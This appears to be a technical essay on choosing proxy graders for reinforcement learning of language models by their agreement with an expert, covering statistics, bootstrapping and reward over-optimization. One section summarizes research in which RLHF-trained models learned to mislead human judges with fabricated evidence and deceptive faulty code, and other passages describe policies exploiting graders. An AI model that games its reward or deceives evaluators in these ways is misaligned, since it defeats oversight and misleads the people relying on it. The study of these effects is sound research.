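Landesberg's within-prompt correlation would show this. It subtracts each prompt's mean and computes a single correlation from all the remaining differences, so topics with larger differences count for more. For these normalized advantages, it is 0.27 for D and 0.63 for E. It needs no extra expert time, so a developer could compute both measures and look more closely at any grader for which they diverge. Averaging the per-topic correlations is safer if a few topics with very large differences would otherwise decide the ranking.

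*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) also separates correlation from spread, but for a different update, in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. It compares the first-order gain from using a proxy definition of success with the gain from using the true one. The ratio of the proxy's gain to the true gain equals the correlation of their advantages times the ratio of their spreads, with each spread measured relative to its mean. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 and twice the relative spread would give 1.2 times the gain, so for this update an imperfect proxy can beat the true reward over a single step.

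### The version with gradients

The trouble with similar stories goes away if one works with the model's weights directly. Let θ stand for the weights and Δθ for their change in one training step. To first order,

ΔJ ≈ ∇J_expert · Δθ

The gradient ∇J_expert lists how fast the expected expert reward would rise as each weight increases. Ye and Benton estimate it by replacing the proxy's scores with the expert's in the formula for the training gradient. If training follows the proxy's gradient exactly, the weight change Δθ is proportional to ∇J_proxy, and the expert reward rises whenever the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees.

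A lemma in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) connects this with the advantage version. For one prompt, the cosine between two such gradients equals the cosine between the two lists of advantages after both lists are transformed by a matrix that records how similarly the responses act on the weights. If the responses have nothing in common and act on the weights equally strongly, the matrix has no effect on the cosine, which then equals the correlation within the prompt. In the example with two similar stories, the matrix turns a correlation of +0.5 into a negative cosine.

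Dividing out the size of the gradients can help here too. In a test where half of the candidate training data had random rewards, *GradAlign* (2026) found that the cosine between gradients separated bad candidates from good ones more clearly than the inner product did.

The gradient version simplifies a real run. Ye and Benton's short-story runs cap the size of the gradient and use the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also makes prompts count for more when their responses get similar proxy scores. The update therefore doesn't point exactly along ∇J_proxy, but the formula with Δθ still applies if Δθ is the actual change in weights.

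The greater obstacle to following a run step by step is that the expert must score every response in every batch, and a developer with those scores could train on the expert reward directly. The advantage version needs only the validation scores, which the developer can collect before training starts and use for every candidate. It also works without access to the model's gradients.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

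Ye and Benton tested the argument on short stories by adding up the predicted changes in expert reward over a run and comparing the total with the observed expert reward. The predictions were too high. The estimate was overwhelmingly positive even while the expert reward was falling. At step 560 the gradient-based estimate turned negative, but the predicted drop was much smaller than the real one.

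They suggest that a story improves gradually, but that incoherence, hallucination or excessive length can ruin it at once. In one of their runs with per-topic prompts, the expert reward dropped sharply at step 700 because the stories became extremely long and switched languages.

Sampling would make such collapses hard to predict. Suppose one story in a hundred has become incoherent and scores 5 instead of 60. Slightly more than half of all 64-story batches would contain no incoherent stories, so estimates from those batches would not reflect them. If training then raised the share of incoherent stories to 20 percent, the average expert score would fall by about ten points. This is consistent with the modest drop predicted at step 560, but it doesn't explain why the estimate stayed positive through long periods of decline.

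Some of the error may also come from swapping the rewards within a batch, because the same stories then determine both the update and its predicted effect. Part of the predicted gain comes from making the good stories in that batch more probable, even though the policy will hardly ever write them again. Estimating the expert's gradient on a separate batch would remove this bias. Ye and Benton's results don't show how much of the error it causes.

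A positive correlation doesn't guarantee a training gain. In later rounds of Ye and Benton's rubric experiment, the expert reward sometimes fell even though the advantage correlation was still positive. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) similarly reported that in three of four simulated environments, reinforcement learning agents learned to raise the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward, even though the two were positively correlated.

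The argument is stronger for ranking graders. If every candidate's forecast is too high by about the same amount, their order stays the same. Similar errors are plausible for twenty rubrics from one recipe, which would train the same policy on the same prompts with the same optimizer. They are less plausible when a rubric is compared with a few-shot prompt, since few-shot prompts tend to fail sooner even when their agreement starts high.

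The argument also applies only to a small step away from the policy whose responses the expert scored, and agreement may change during the 50 steps before the next check. For larger changes to the policy, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a worst-case bound instead of an estimate. If two rubrics have correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 and the difference isn't sampling error, the formula predicts that the first step will be 20 percent more effective with the second rubric, provided the spread of the expert's scores is similar across prompts. The failed forecasts are a good reason to ignore the 20 percent figure, but a developer choosing between the two should still pick the second.

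## How far can a measured agreement score be trusted?

A grader's advantage correlation is an estimate from a sample of responses, and another sample would give a different number. Ye and Benton find that measuring it cleanly takes on the order of 1,000 expert-scored responses. Their validation sets of 800 stories and 960 research plans are about that size.

A rough calculation shows why a hundred would be too few. If the true correlation is 0.4, the correlation measured on sixteen responses to one prompt is typically off by about 0.22. The true correlation also varies by topic, since a grader may agree with the expert more on ghost stories than on satire. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2. The two sources of error combine to √(0.22² + 0.2²), or about 0.30 per topic, and averaging over 50 topics (800 stories) divides this by √50. This gives a standard error, the typical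 distance between the estimate and the true value, of about 0.04. A grader with a measured correlation of 0.40 could easily have a true correlation of 0.33 or 0.47. If the same 800 stories covered only ten topics, the standard error would be about 0.07.

### Resampling the validation set

In practice nobody knows in advance how much topics differ. Ye and Benton therefore estimate their uncertainties with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one at hand. For the short stories, it works like this:

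1. Draw 50 prompts at random from the 50 in the validation set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some prompts come up several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn prompt, draw sixteen of its sixteen responses in the same way, keeping the expert's and the grader's scores for a response together.
3. Compute the advantage correlation on this artificial set.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.

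The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95 percent of them form a confidence interval.

Resampling only the responses would treat the 50 topics as the only ones that matter. In the example above, it would give a standard error of 0.03 instead of 0.04. Resampling both topics and responses would overestimate the standard error somewhat, at about 0.05, because the measured differences between topics already include the error from having only sixteen responses per topic, and resampling the responses adds that error again.

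Comparing two graders takes fewer samples than these figures suggest. Suppose two rubrics score 0.50 and 0.56 on the same stories, each with a standard error of 0.04. Their errors tend to be correlated, because a sample with many topics on which any small model would agree with the expert inflates both scores and hardly changes the difference between them. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is only 0.025, and the second rubric is very probably better. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be 0.057, and the difference of 0.06 could well be chance.

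The bootstrap accounts for the stories the two graders share if the developer computes both correlations on every artificial set and takes their difference. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) pair their comparisons this way in *AltRA-Test* to test whether a model can replace a human annotator. Checking whether the graders' separate confidence intervals overlap ignores the information in the shared stories and would often lead a developer to treat a real difference as a tie.

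### The best of twenty looks better than it is

A developer who picks the proxy reward model with the highest of twenty agreement scores is partly selecting for luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this problem applies to decisions in general. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high, because an overestimated option is more likely to be chosen.

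Suppose twenty rubrics all have a true correlation of 0.40, and each is measured with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring rubric will score about 0.40 + 1.87 × 0.05 = 0.49 by chance. The developer loses nothing by choosing it, but would be wrong to expect better training from it than from the other nineteen. With two hundred such rubrics, the top score would rise to about 0.54, because the largest draw would lie on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean.

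If the true correlations also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the measured scores have a variance of 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0125, of which 0.0100, or four fifths, comes from real differences. The rubric with the highest measured score scores about 0.61 on average, and its true correlation averages about 0.57. The truly best of the twenty would average 0.59. Choosing by the noisy score gives a true correlation about 0.02 lower than choosing with perfect knowledge, and 0.17 higher than choosing at random.

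Smith and Winkler analyzed a similar case with three options whose true values are equally spaced. The figures below come from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed an error in a simulation. Gaps and disappointments are measured in standard deviations of the estimates.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
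|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Even when the choice is right three times out of four, the winner's score is too high by about half a standard error. The original paper had estimated this excess as only 0.22 at a gap of 1.

Whether a search over rubrics is worthwhile depends on how much of the measurement error the candidates share, because an error that raises or lowers all their scores together does not affect their order. If Ye and Benton's figure of about 0.1 in either direction is the full range of twenty candidates, the standard deviation of their scores is only about 0.054, since twenty normal draws span 3.7 standard deviations on average. With independent errors of 0.05, nearly nine tenths of the variance would be due to chance, and the search would achieve very little. In the earlier example with two rubrics, however, the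 error specific to each rubric is only about 0.018. With errors of that size, nearly nine tenths of the variance would come from real differences between the candidates. A developer can find out which case applies by bootstrapping the differences between candidates' scores.

The simplest remedy is to have the expert score a fresh set of responses and measure only the winning rubric on it. Luck in the first set does not carry over to the second, so the new score is right on average. The fresh set matters when a decision depends on the level of agreement, such as whether 0.5 is good enough to start training or whether to pay for thousands of critiques and fine-tune a grader instead. A developer who only wants to know which rubric to use does not need one. With two hundred fresh responses, the standard error would be about 0.08, which is small enough to tell 0.6 from 0.4 but not from 0.5.

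Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which here means moving each score towards the average of all candidates. In the second example above, four fifths of the variance is real, so the winner's lead of 0.21 shrinks to 0.17. The correction takes no further expert time, and it keeps the candidates in the same order if every candidate is measured against expert scores for the same responses. The order can change if the developer measured one candidate on 100 stories and the others on 800, because the score from the smaller sample moves further towards the average.

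### An expert who is not consistent

The expert's scores contain noise too. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, Ye and Benton found that its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Even a grader that knew the expert's long-run average score for every story could not predict this variation, so its measured correlation would stay below 1. The highest correlation it could reach follows from the earlier formula for a noisy grader, with r = 1 and a single grading:

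ceiling = √( v / (v + s²) )

Here v and s² describe the expert's scores instead of the grader's. If the quality of stories on one topic has a standard deviation of 8 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5, the ceiling is 8/√(64 + 20.25), or 0.87. A grader with a true correlation of 0.60 would have a measured correlation of about 0.52. Dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling gives the true correlation.

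Two separate gradings by this expert would correlate at only 0.87², or 0.76. A good grader can therefore match the expert's scores more closely than a second grading by the expert would, because it adds less noise.

The ceiling depends on how much the responses differ. If the stories on a topic differ by only 4 points, the ceiling falls to 0.66, even though the expert is as consistent as before. Measured correlations from two policies are therefore hard to compare if one policy's stories are much more uniform than the other's.

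The ceiling matters little when choosing among rubrics, because it lowers every candidate's correlation by about the same proportion. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps shrink by 13 percent and become slightly harder to detect.

Averaging repeated gradings by the expert raises the ceiling to 0.93 with two gradings per story and 0.96 with four, but grading new stories is usually a better use of the expert's time. With 800 gradings available, having 400 stories graded twice instead of 800 graded once would raise the measured correlations by about 7 percent, but it would also raise the standard error by about 41 percent. A second grading can never raise the correlation by more than 41 percent, however noisy the expert is, so new stories are the better choice as long as grading is the main cost.

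Repeating a small number of gradings is still useful for measuring the noise. If an expert scores 50 stories twice, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates s². A human expert should do the second round late enough to have forgotten the first scores.

### Experts who disagree

Different experts vary more than one expert does from day to day. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected ten datasets in which several people had judged the same items. Four of them involve judging the quality of text:

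| Task | Judges | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Rating summaries from 1 to 5 | 3 experts | correlation 0.74 |
| Rating the quality of prompts from 1 to 5 | 13 skilled annotators | correlation 0.41 |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | same verdict in 66% of cases |
| Judging emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | same verdict in 69% of cases |

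These figures cover all items together, and agreement within a prompt may well be lower.

A correlation with a human's scores thus means little without knowing how well humans agree on the task. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of prompts had a correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings, and the model did about as well as a typical annotator. GPT-4o's ratings of summaries had a higher correlation, 0.54, but the model did not do as well as a typical annotator on that task.

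Calderon and colleagues reached these verdicts with a test that leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, the test compares the model's judgement and the absent annotator's judgement with those of the remaining annotators. The model's score is the share of items on which its judgement is at least as close to theirs as the absent annotator's is, and the annotator is scored the same way. A paired t-test then checks whether the model's score is significantly higher than the annotator's score minus a deduction for the cost of human work, which is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model may replace the annotators if it passes this test against at least half of them, with a correction for running several tests.

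GPT-4o-mini won against twelve of the thirteen people who rated prompts. None of the six models passed on the summaries or the chatbot conversations with plain instructions, but two passed on the summaries when their prompts included four graded examples. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test requires several people who have each made enough judgements to compare, and a record of who made each judgement. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar and colleagues drop these requirements. Their bootstrap resamples the items, draws three human judgements for each and replaces one of the three with the model's. The model passes if, with 95 percent confidence, this replacement increases disagreement among the three judgements by no more than 10 percent. Of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, 71 passed. When each model used the best of five prompting methods,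 95 passed, though some of that increase may be luck if the same items were used to choose the method and run the test.

About 100 items were often enough for this test, while Ye and Benton need about 1,000. But testing whether a model is roughly as good as a person requires less precision than ranking twenty similar rubrics.

A developer might use such a test before replacing experts with a large model, but it is poor for choosing a training reward. On the summaries, Mistral's small model had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, yet it came at least as close to them as a randomly chosen expert on 62 percent of items. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but did this on only 48 percent. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the ratings. If most summaries get the same high rating, a grader that gives that rating to everything will usually be close to the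 experts. The policy would learn nothing from that grader in GRPO, because every response would get the same reward.

Disagreement also affects how a developer should divide work between experts. If two novelists share the validation set, each should score all sixteen stories on a topic. If one is much harsher than the other, the difference cancels out when the scores become advantages. If each novelist scored only eight of the sixteen, the difference in severity would look like a difference in quality between the stories. Differences in taste do not cancel in either arrangement, and a grader that agrees fairly well with both novelists may match neither closely.

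### Errors that experts share

More responses, repeated gradings and a second expert reduce random error, but they do not help when experts consistently make the same mistake. If experts overrate confident writing, a grader that also overrates it will get a higher agreement score than one that doesn't.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found errors of this kind in tasks with known answers, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the first task, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The question-answering task used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and the other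 on judgements of answers to such questions.

| | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that humans accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct barely rose in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed every test the students thought of.

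The programming task shows how choosing a grader by agreement can go wrong. In a pilot study, the students had relied on two or three simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this with a reward that checked only whether a program passed the two easiest of its official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between students. Actual correctness, which required passing all the tests, had a correlation of only 0.49. A developer who picked the reward that agreed more with the students would have chosen the two easy tests. But when Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

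The results for the questions are much less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passage. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers sound more convincing but can't teach it to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the general reward model the full text, and replaced the policy with a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

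They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two cases, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, so the measured rise in wrongly accepted programs may overestimate the rise under ordinary training. The limit does not account for the correlations, which show that students agreed more with a shallow test than with a thorough one.

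The right answers in both tasks also came from people, but they had no time limit. This suggests a check for work without an answer key. An expert who normally spends half an hour on a research plan could spend a day on each of twenty plans, looking up the cited work and trying out the riskiest step. Twenty plans are far too few to rank graders, but the expert may find that the quick scores reward confident plans that don't work. The expert should repeat the check on plans written after some training, because Wen and colleagues found that the judges' error rate rose as the policy learned.

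## Does the better-matched of two similar graders train a better model?

Among rubrics, the one that agrees better with the expert usually trains the better model, according to Ye and Benton, who ran what seems to be the only direct test. They trained policies against rubrics that differed in their initial agreement with the expert, and compared the results. The test is small. It gives a developer a reason to prefer the better-matched rubric, but not a way to predict how good the trained model will be.

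### The two settings

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories. Under the instructions for the expert, Claude Opus 4.1, a great story must be coherent and technically sound, clichés and explicit philosophical musings count against it, and the choice of theme doesn't matter. The instructions also call for scores precise enough that a difference of even one or two points is meaningful, but Opus's scores for the same story vary by 4 to 5 points.

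In the other setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a short proposal for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to be one that a full-time researcher could carry out in about a week, on a budget of $30,000 a month, without making further design decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans on a scale where 0 was a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, 50 was one from a median alignment researcher and 100 was one from a world-class alignment researcher.

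Ye and Benton used 500 story topics, eight per step, so each topic came up about once every 63 steps. Unlike many training setups, theirs did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, so little besides the grader kept the stories sensible. They capped responses at 5,000 tokens, enough for stories several times the requested length.

One baseline is to train directly on the expert's scores, which raised the expert reward by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. These gains are defined as a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 100 percent. The other baseline is to have the small model grade with a plain prompt that contains only the expert's grading instructions. A developer can write this prompt without collecting any expert gradings.

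The two gains are on different scales. On the scale for research plans, 18 points is a little over a third of the distance from a median researcher to a world-class one, taking the expert's scores at face value. The story scale has no such reference points. One percent of PGR corresponds to 0.39 points for stories and 0.18 for plans, so the same error in the expert's average score distorts the PGR for plans about twice as much.

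### Rubrics with different starting agreement

Ye and Benton found that rubrics with higher initial agreement "usually" led to better training. They don't estimate how many points of expert reward an extra 0.1 of correlation would add, or how high agreement must be before training is worth starting.

They also observe that better proxy reward models "generally" have higher and more robust agreement with the expert. This helps a developer less than it may seem, because a developer has to infer quality from agreement, not agreement from quality. Suppose five of twenty rubrics would train a good policy, and that four of those five and eight of the other fifteen have high agreement. A developer who picks a high-agreement rubric would then get a good one 4 times in 12, or 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when picking at random. The comparison of rubrics by initial agreement is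 more useful because it starts from what a developer can measure.

The comparison does not show that higher agreement causes better training, because rubrics differ in many ways at once. For example, a rubric with clear rules for counting plot holes may agree better with the expert and also be harder for the policy to exploit. Its agreement score would then partly reflect how hard it is to exploit. A developer choosing among twenty rubrics can use the agreement score without knowing why it works. Relying on the score becomes riskier after thousands of rounds of rewriting rubrics to raise it, because the rewriting may raise the score without adding the other good qualities that used to accompany it.

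### Few-shot prompts and the plain prompt

Policies over-optimized against few-shot prompts sooner than against rubrics, even when initial agreement with the experts was high. A developer who ranked both kinds of grader together by agreement and chose the top one could therefore have picked a grader that stopped being reliable earlier in training.

The test also doesn't give a minimum level of agreement that guarantees improvement. Ye and Benton warn that training against a grader with positive agreement "sometimes but not always" raises the expert reward. If one rubric has an advantage correlation of 0.3 and another has 0.2, the first is the better choice, but training against either might make the policy worse.

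The plain prompt is the most awkward comparison for anyone planning to search over rubrics. The point values in this table are PGR multiplied by the gain from training on expert scores:

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Training on expert scores | 39 points (100%) | 18 points (100%) |
| Rubrics | up to 35%, about 14 points | about 35%, about 6 points |
| Plain prompt | 8%, about 3 points | 39%, about 7 points |

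For stories, the rubrics recovered more than four times as much as the plain prompt, using about one fiftieth of the expert samples needed to train on expert scores. If training on expert scores takes 1,600 steps, that is roughly 2,000 gradings instead of 102,400. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the plain prompt, even though Ye and Benton had chosen the three best-matched rubrics of ten.

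The plain prompt's lead of four percentage points is only 0.7 points on the expert's scale, which is too small to conclude that rubrics made things worse. The rubrics did cost more, because the developer had to pay for 960 expert gradings to choose among them. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to assign scores. Most of the guidance in the rubrics may have been redundant for Haiku 4.5. Over-optimization was also more sudden with research plans than with stories, and writing new rubrics often did little to raise agreement.

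A developer should therefore measure the plain prompt's agreement as well as the rubrics'. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the plain prompt comes from a different procedure, but rubrics that can't clearly beat it on the validation responses are probably not worth using. If the rubrics do beat it, the result for stories is encouraging, although one task is limited evidence.

The large improvement for stories doesn't show how much choosing rubrics by their agreement with experts contributed. The rubrics drew on expert critiques, the final grader combined three rubrics, and Ye and Benton updated the rubrics as the policy changed. The plain prompt had none of these advantages. Isolating the effect of the choice would require comparing the best-matched rubrics with randomly chosen ones, with everything else the same.

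Prompts written for individual tasks did not close the gap either. Prompt-based methods recovered at most about a third of it across both settings, and for research plans they generally failed to beat the plain prompt.

For stories, the per-task method also needs 3,000 expert gradings per round, at six per topic. Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuned story grader started from the same number and recovered around 80 percent of the gap. A developer who can collect that many gradings should therefore consider fine-tuning before searching for a better prompt.

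### What one or two runs can show

Ye and Benton trained only one or two policies per method. They describe the variation between random seeds as significant but small relative to the differences between methods. That is a reasonable justification for so few runs when comparing a prompted grader that recovers 35 percent of the gap with a fine-tuned one that recovers 80 percent. It is much weaker when comparing two rubrics from the same recipe, whose effects on training may differ by only a few points.

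Suppose the final expert rewards of identical runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, and one rubric is better than another by 3 points on average. With one run per rubric, the better rubric scores higher 76 percent of the time. Two runs per rubric raise this to 84 percent, and six raise it to 96 percent. The number of rubrics matters too. With only three, their order by agreement will match their order by results one time in six even if agreement has nothing to do with training.

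Noise can also hide a strong relationship. Suppose that a rubric's true agreement has a correlation of 0.8 with the average gain it would produce over many runs. Given two such rubrics, the one with the higher true agreement is then better about 80 percent of the time. In an actual experiment, both quantities are uncertain. If a fifth of the variance in measured agreement is sampling error, and half the variance in the results of single runs comes from the random seed, the observed correlation is

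0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5 = 0.51

With a correlation of 0.51, the rubric with the higher measured agreement produces the better single run only about 67 percent of the time. But a developer who chooses by measured agreement would still pick the rubric that is better on average about 75 percent of the time, because the random seed affects the outcome of a run but not the quality of the rubric. The exceptions implied by "usually" may be cases where agreement was misleading or unlucky runs, and one or two runs per method are too few to tell which.

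The result also depends on when one measures it. A policy trained on one rubric might gain 12 points by step 300 and then collapse, while a policy trained on another gains 10 points by step 500 and stays there. The first rubric is better if the developer checks often enough to stop training before the collapse, but not if the developer can run only a few checks.

Checking a policy often during training can overstate its peak score, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If the expert's scores for a policy's responses have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 100 responses has a standard error of 1 point. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would then look about 1.5 points better than it is. For research plans, that would add more than 8 percentage points to the PGR, twice the difference between the rubrics and the plain prompt.

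*Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with rubrics, discloses a choice of this kind. In its training experiment, the researchers tracked scores on 81 validation prompts at ten checkpoints and selected step 25 after seeing that it had the highest average, 0.795, compared with 0.756 before training.

Ye and Benton took their validation prompts from the set on which they evaluate the trained policies. The policies don't train on these prompts, so this is not the usual leak of test data into training. But the selection favours rubrics that work well on particular topics, and the policies are then evaluated on the same topics. If a rubric is unusually good at judging ghost stories and the set contains many prompts for them, the rubric will have both a high agreement score and a good training result. Agreement might predict training results somewhat less well on new topics.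 The effect is probably small with 50 varied topics, and setting aside separate prompts for validation would have easily avoided it.

### When the expert is a model

Ye and Benton acknowledge that a language model is a simplification of a human expert, even though its feedback varies a good deal. The simplification probably makes their rubrics look better, because the model that plays the expert also writes the rubrics. It is describing its own taste, so it can fill gaps in the ten graded examples with preferences that the examples don't reveal. When a novelist provides the critiques, the rubric writer has to infer someone else's taste and may get it wrong. Such errors would lower the agreement of all the rubrics, but it isn't clear whether they would also weaken the link between agreement and training results.

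For research plans, the policy, the grader and the expert were all versions of Claude. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) points out that language models have preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. A general preference for Claude's plans would do little harm here, because Haiku 4.5 wrote every plan and GRPO ignores a bonus that all responses share. But a preference for the plans most typical of Claude would not cancel out, and if Haiku and Opus share it, the plain prompt would agree well with the expert for a reason unrelated to research quality. This might help explain why the plain prompt did so much better with plans than with stories, where Qwen had to match Claude's taste, but Ye and Benton did not test it.

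Using several unrelated models as the expert would reduce this risk. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked training results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed that it was. Compared with human graders on medicine and science, the models each scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to each possible verdict. These scores are within the range of agreement between humans, but the paper still treats the panel as a stronger reference and not as the truth. The panel is easier to use for factual criteria than for short stories, where requiring three models to agree might favour conventional writing.

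A less expensive option is to keep the original expert and add a second judge at the end. *Autorubric* did this after training with Gemini 3 Flash as both grader and evaluator. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from the model before and after training, the improvement was 0.023 instead of 0.039. The trained model's average was again 0.795, but the untrained model scored higher, at 0.772. Because the judge and the responses both changed, it is unclear which caused the smaller improvement. Ye and Benton could avoid this problem by having a second judge score the same stories Opus scored.

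### The closest comparisons

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Ye and Benton's comparison. The closest experiments either change something other than the rubric or compare rubrics from different recipes.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes a new way to generate rubrics and compares it with several existing ones. The researchers generated rubrics for 2,000 user queries and trained three small policies on the resulting rewards. Every method improved the policies, and *RubricArmor* came first in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and metric. The paper attributes this to the higher quality of its rubrics. That fits the idea that better rubrics train better policies, but Ye and Benton's advice doesn't cover comparisons between different methods. The 15 results are also not independent, because they come from only three policies, each measured on the same five metrics.

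*QUBRIC* (2026) seems to be a counterexample. The researchers changed only the model that applied the rubrics, keeping the rubrics, starting policy and training settings the same. A model with 32 billion parameters, one with 235 billion and a leading commercial model all produced policies of comparable quality. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with their five judges.

These findings conflict with each other more than with Ye and Benton's. Larger models don't necessarily agree better with an expert about which of two responses is better, and *QUBRIC* concludes that a judge's general capability matters less than how reliably it applies a rubric and separates good responses from bad. If the three judges in *QUBRIC* ranked responses in much the same way, we would expect them to produce similar policies. If their agreement with a trusted judge differed widely, the similarity of the policies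 would be evidence against relying on agreement, at least for comparing grading models.

A more decisive test of Ye and Benton's advice would train six policies on each of three rubrics, the best-matched, the middle and the worst-matched of twenty, without updating the rubrics during training. Before training, the researchers would choose the step at which to compare the policies. They would use topics that played no part in measuring agreement. At 64 responses per step, 18 runs of 500 steps would require the proxy grader to score 576,000 responses. The expert would score only the final stories, 200 from each policy. That is 3,600 gradings, about as many as 56 steps of training on the expert's own scores would require. The results would give a first estimate of how many points the expert's scores change with a given difference in agreement.

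## Do other experiments find that agreement predicts training results?

Several earlier experiments compared the accuracy of reward models with the results of optimizing against them. More accurate reward models generally gave better results. Accuracy predicted the results better when the reward model only picked the best of several responses than when a policy was trained against it. Most of these reward models were networks trained on preference data rather than prompted graders, and they often differed from each other in more than accuracy.

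### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, came closest to varying agreement alone. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied misled readers.) They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same set of about 105,000 pairs of responses, each labelled with the better response. The ten differed only in the share of labels that the researchers had flipped at random. Each reward model served in turn as the expert, with the other nine as its proxies, which gave 90 combinations of expert and proxy.

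For each combination, Wen and colleagues measured the proxy's pairwise accuracy on 2,733 prompts from the RewardBench benchmark. They also measured the PGR of the policy optimized against the proxy, though they use a different name for PGR.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights stay the same. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO, changes the weights, so the policy can become more likely to write responses it almost never wrote before.

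| Correlation of accuracy with the result | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Kendall's tau is the easiest of these statistics to use when choosing between proxies. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.47 means that the more accurate of two proxies trained the better policy in about 73 percent of comparisons. For best-of-n selection, the more accurate proxy gave the better result in 83 percent. These results fit Ye and Benton's finding that rubrics with higher agreement "usually" train better.

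A developer with many candidate proxies wants to know how good the top-ranked one is. Wen and colleagues took the policy trained with the most accurate of nine proxies and scored it 1 if it was the best of the nine policies, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. The average for PPO was 0.52, about the same as always coming second. Picking a proxy at random would average 0.31.

These figures are less certain than they would be with 90 independent combinations, because the combinations reuse the same ten policies for each method. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues tried PPO with different penalties for moving away from the starting policy. Without a penalty, as in the main experiment, Spearman's correlation was 0.48 instead of 0.61. With a moderate penalty it rose to 0.67, perhaps because the policy's responses stayed closer to the kind on which accuracy is informative. Ye and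 Benton trained without a penalty, so the lower figures are more relevant to their work.

Random flips are also fairly mild errors, because they don't favour any particular style. Rubrics differ in what they reward, and a policy can exploit the faults of each. Agreement could therefore predict training results less well for twenty rubrics than for these ten reward models.

### Which measure of agreement predicted best

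Wen and colleagues also compared ways of measuring agreement. They sampled five responses per prompt, computed several measures from them, and checked how well each predicted the ranking of the results. The baseline was pairwise accuracy with two responses per prompt.

| Measure of agreement | Spearman's correlation with best-of-n results | With PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
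| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Pearson correlation within each prompt, averaged | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The third row shows the advantage correlation that Ye and Benton use. It did slightly better than pairwise accuracy on the same five responses, but the difference is smaller than the variation between samples of responses. A developer who can get only comparisons from an expert, not scores, therefore loses little by using pairwise accuracy.

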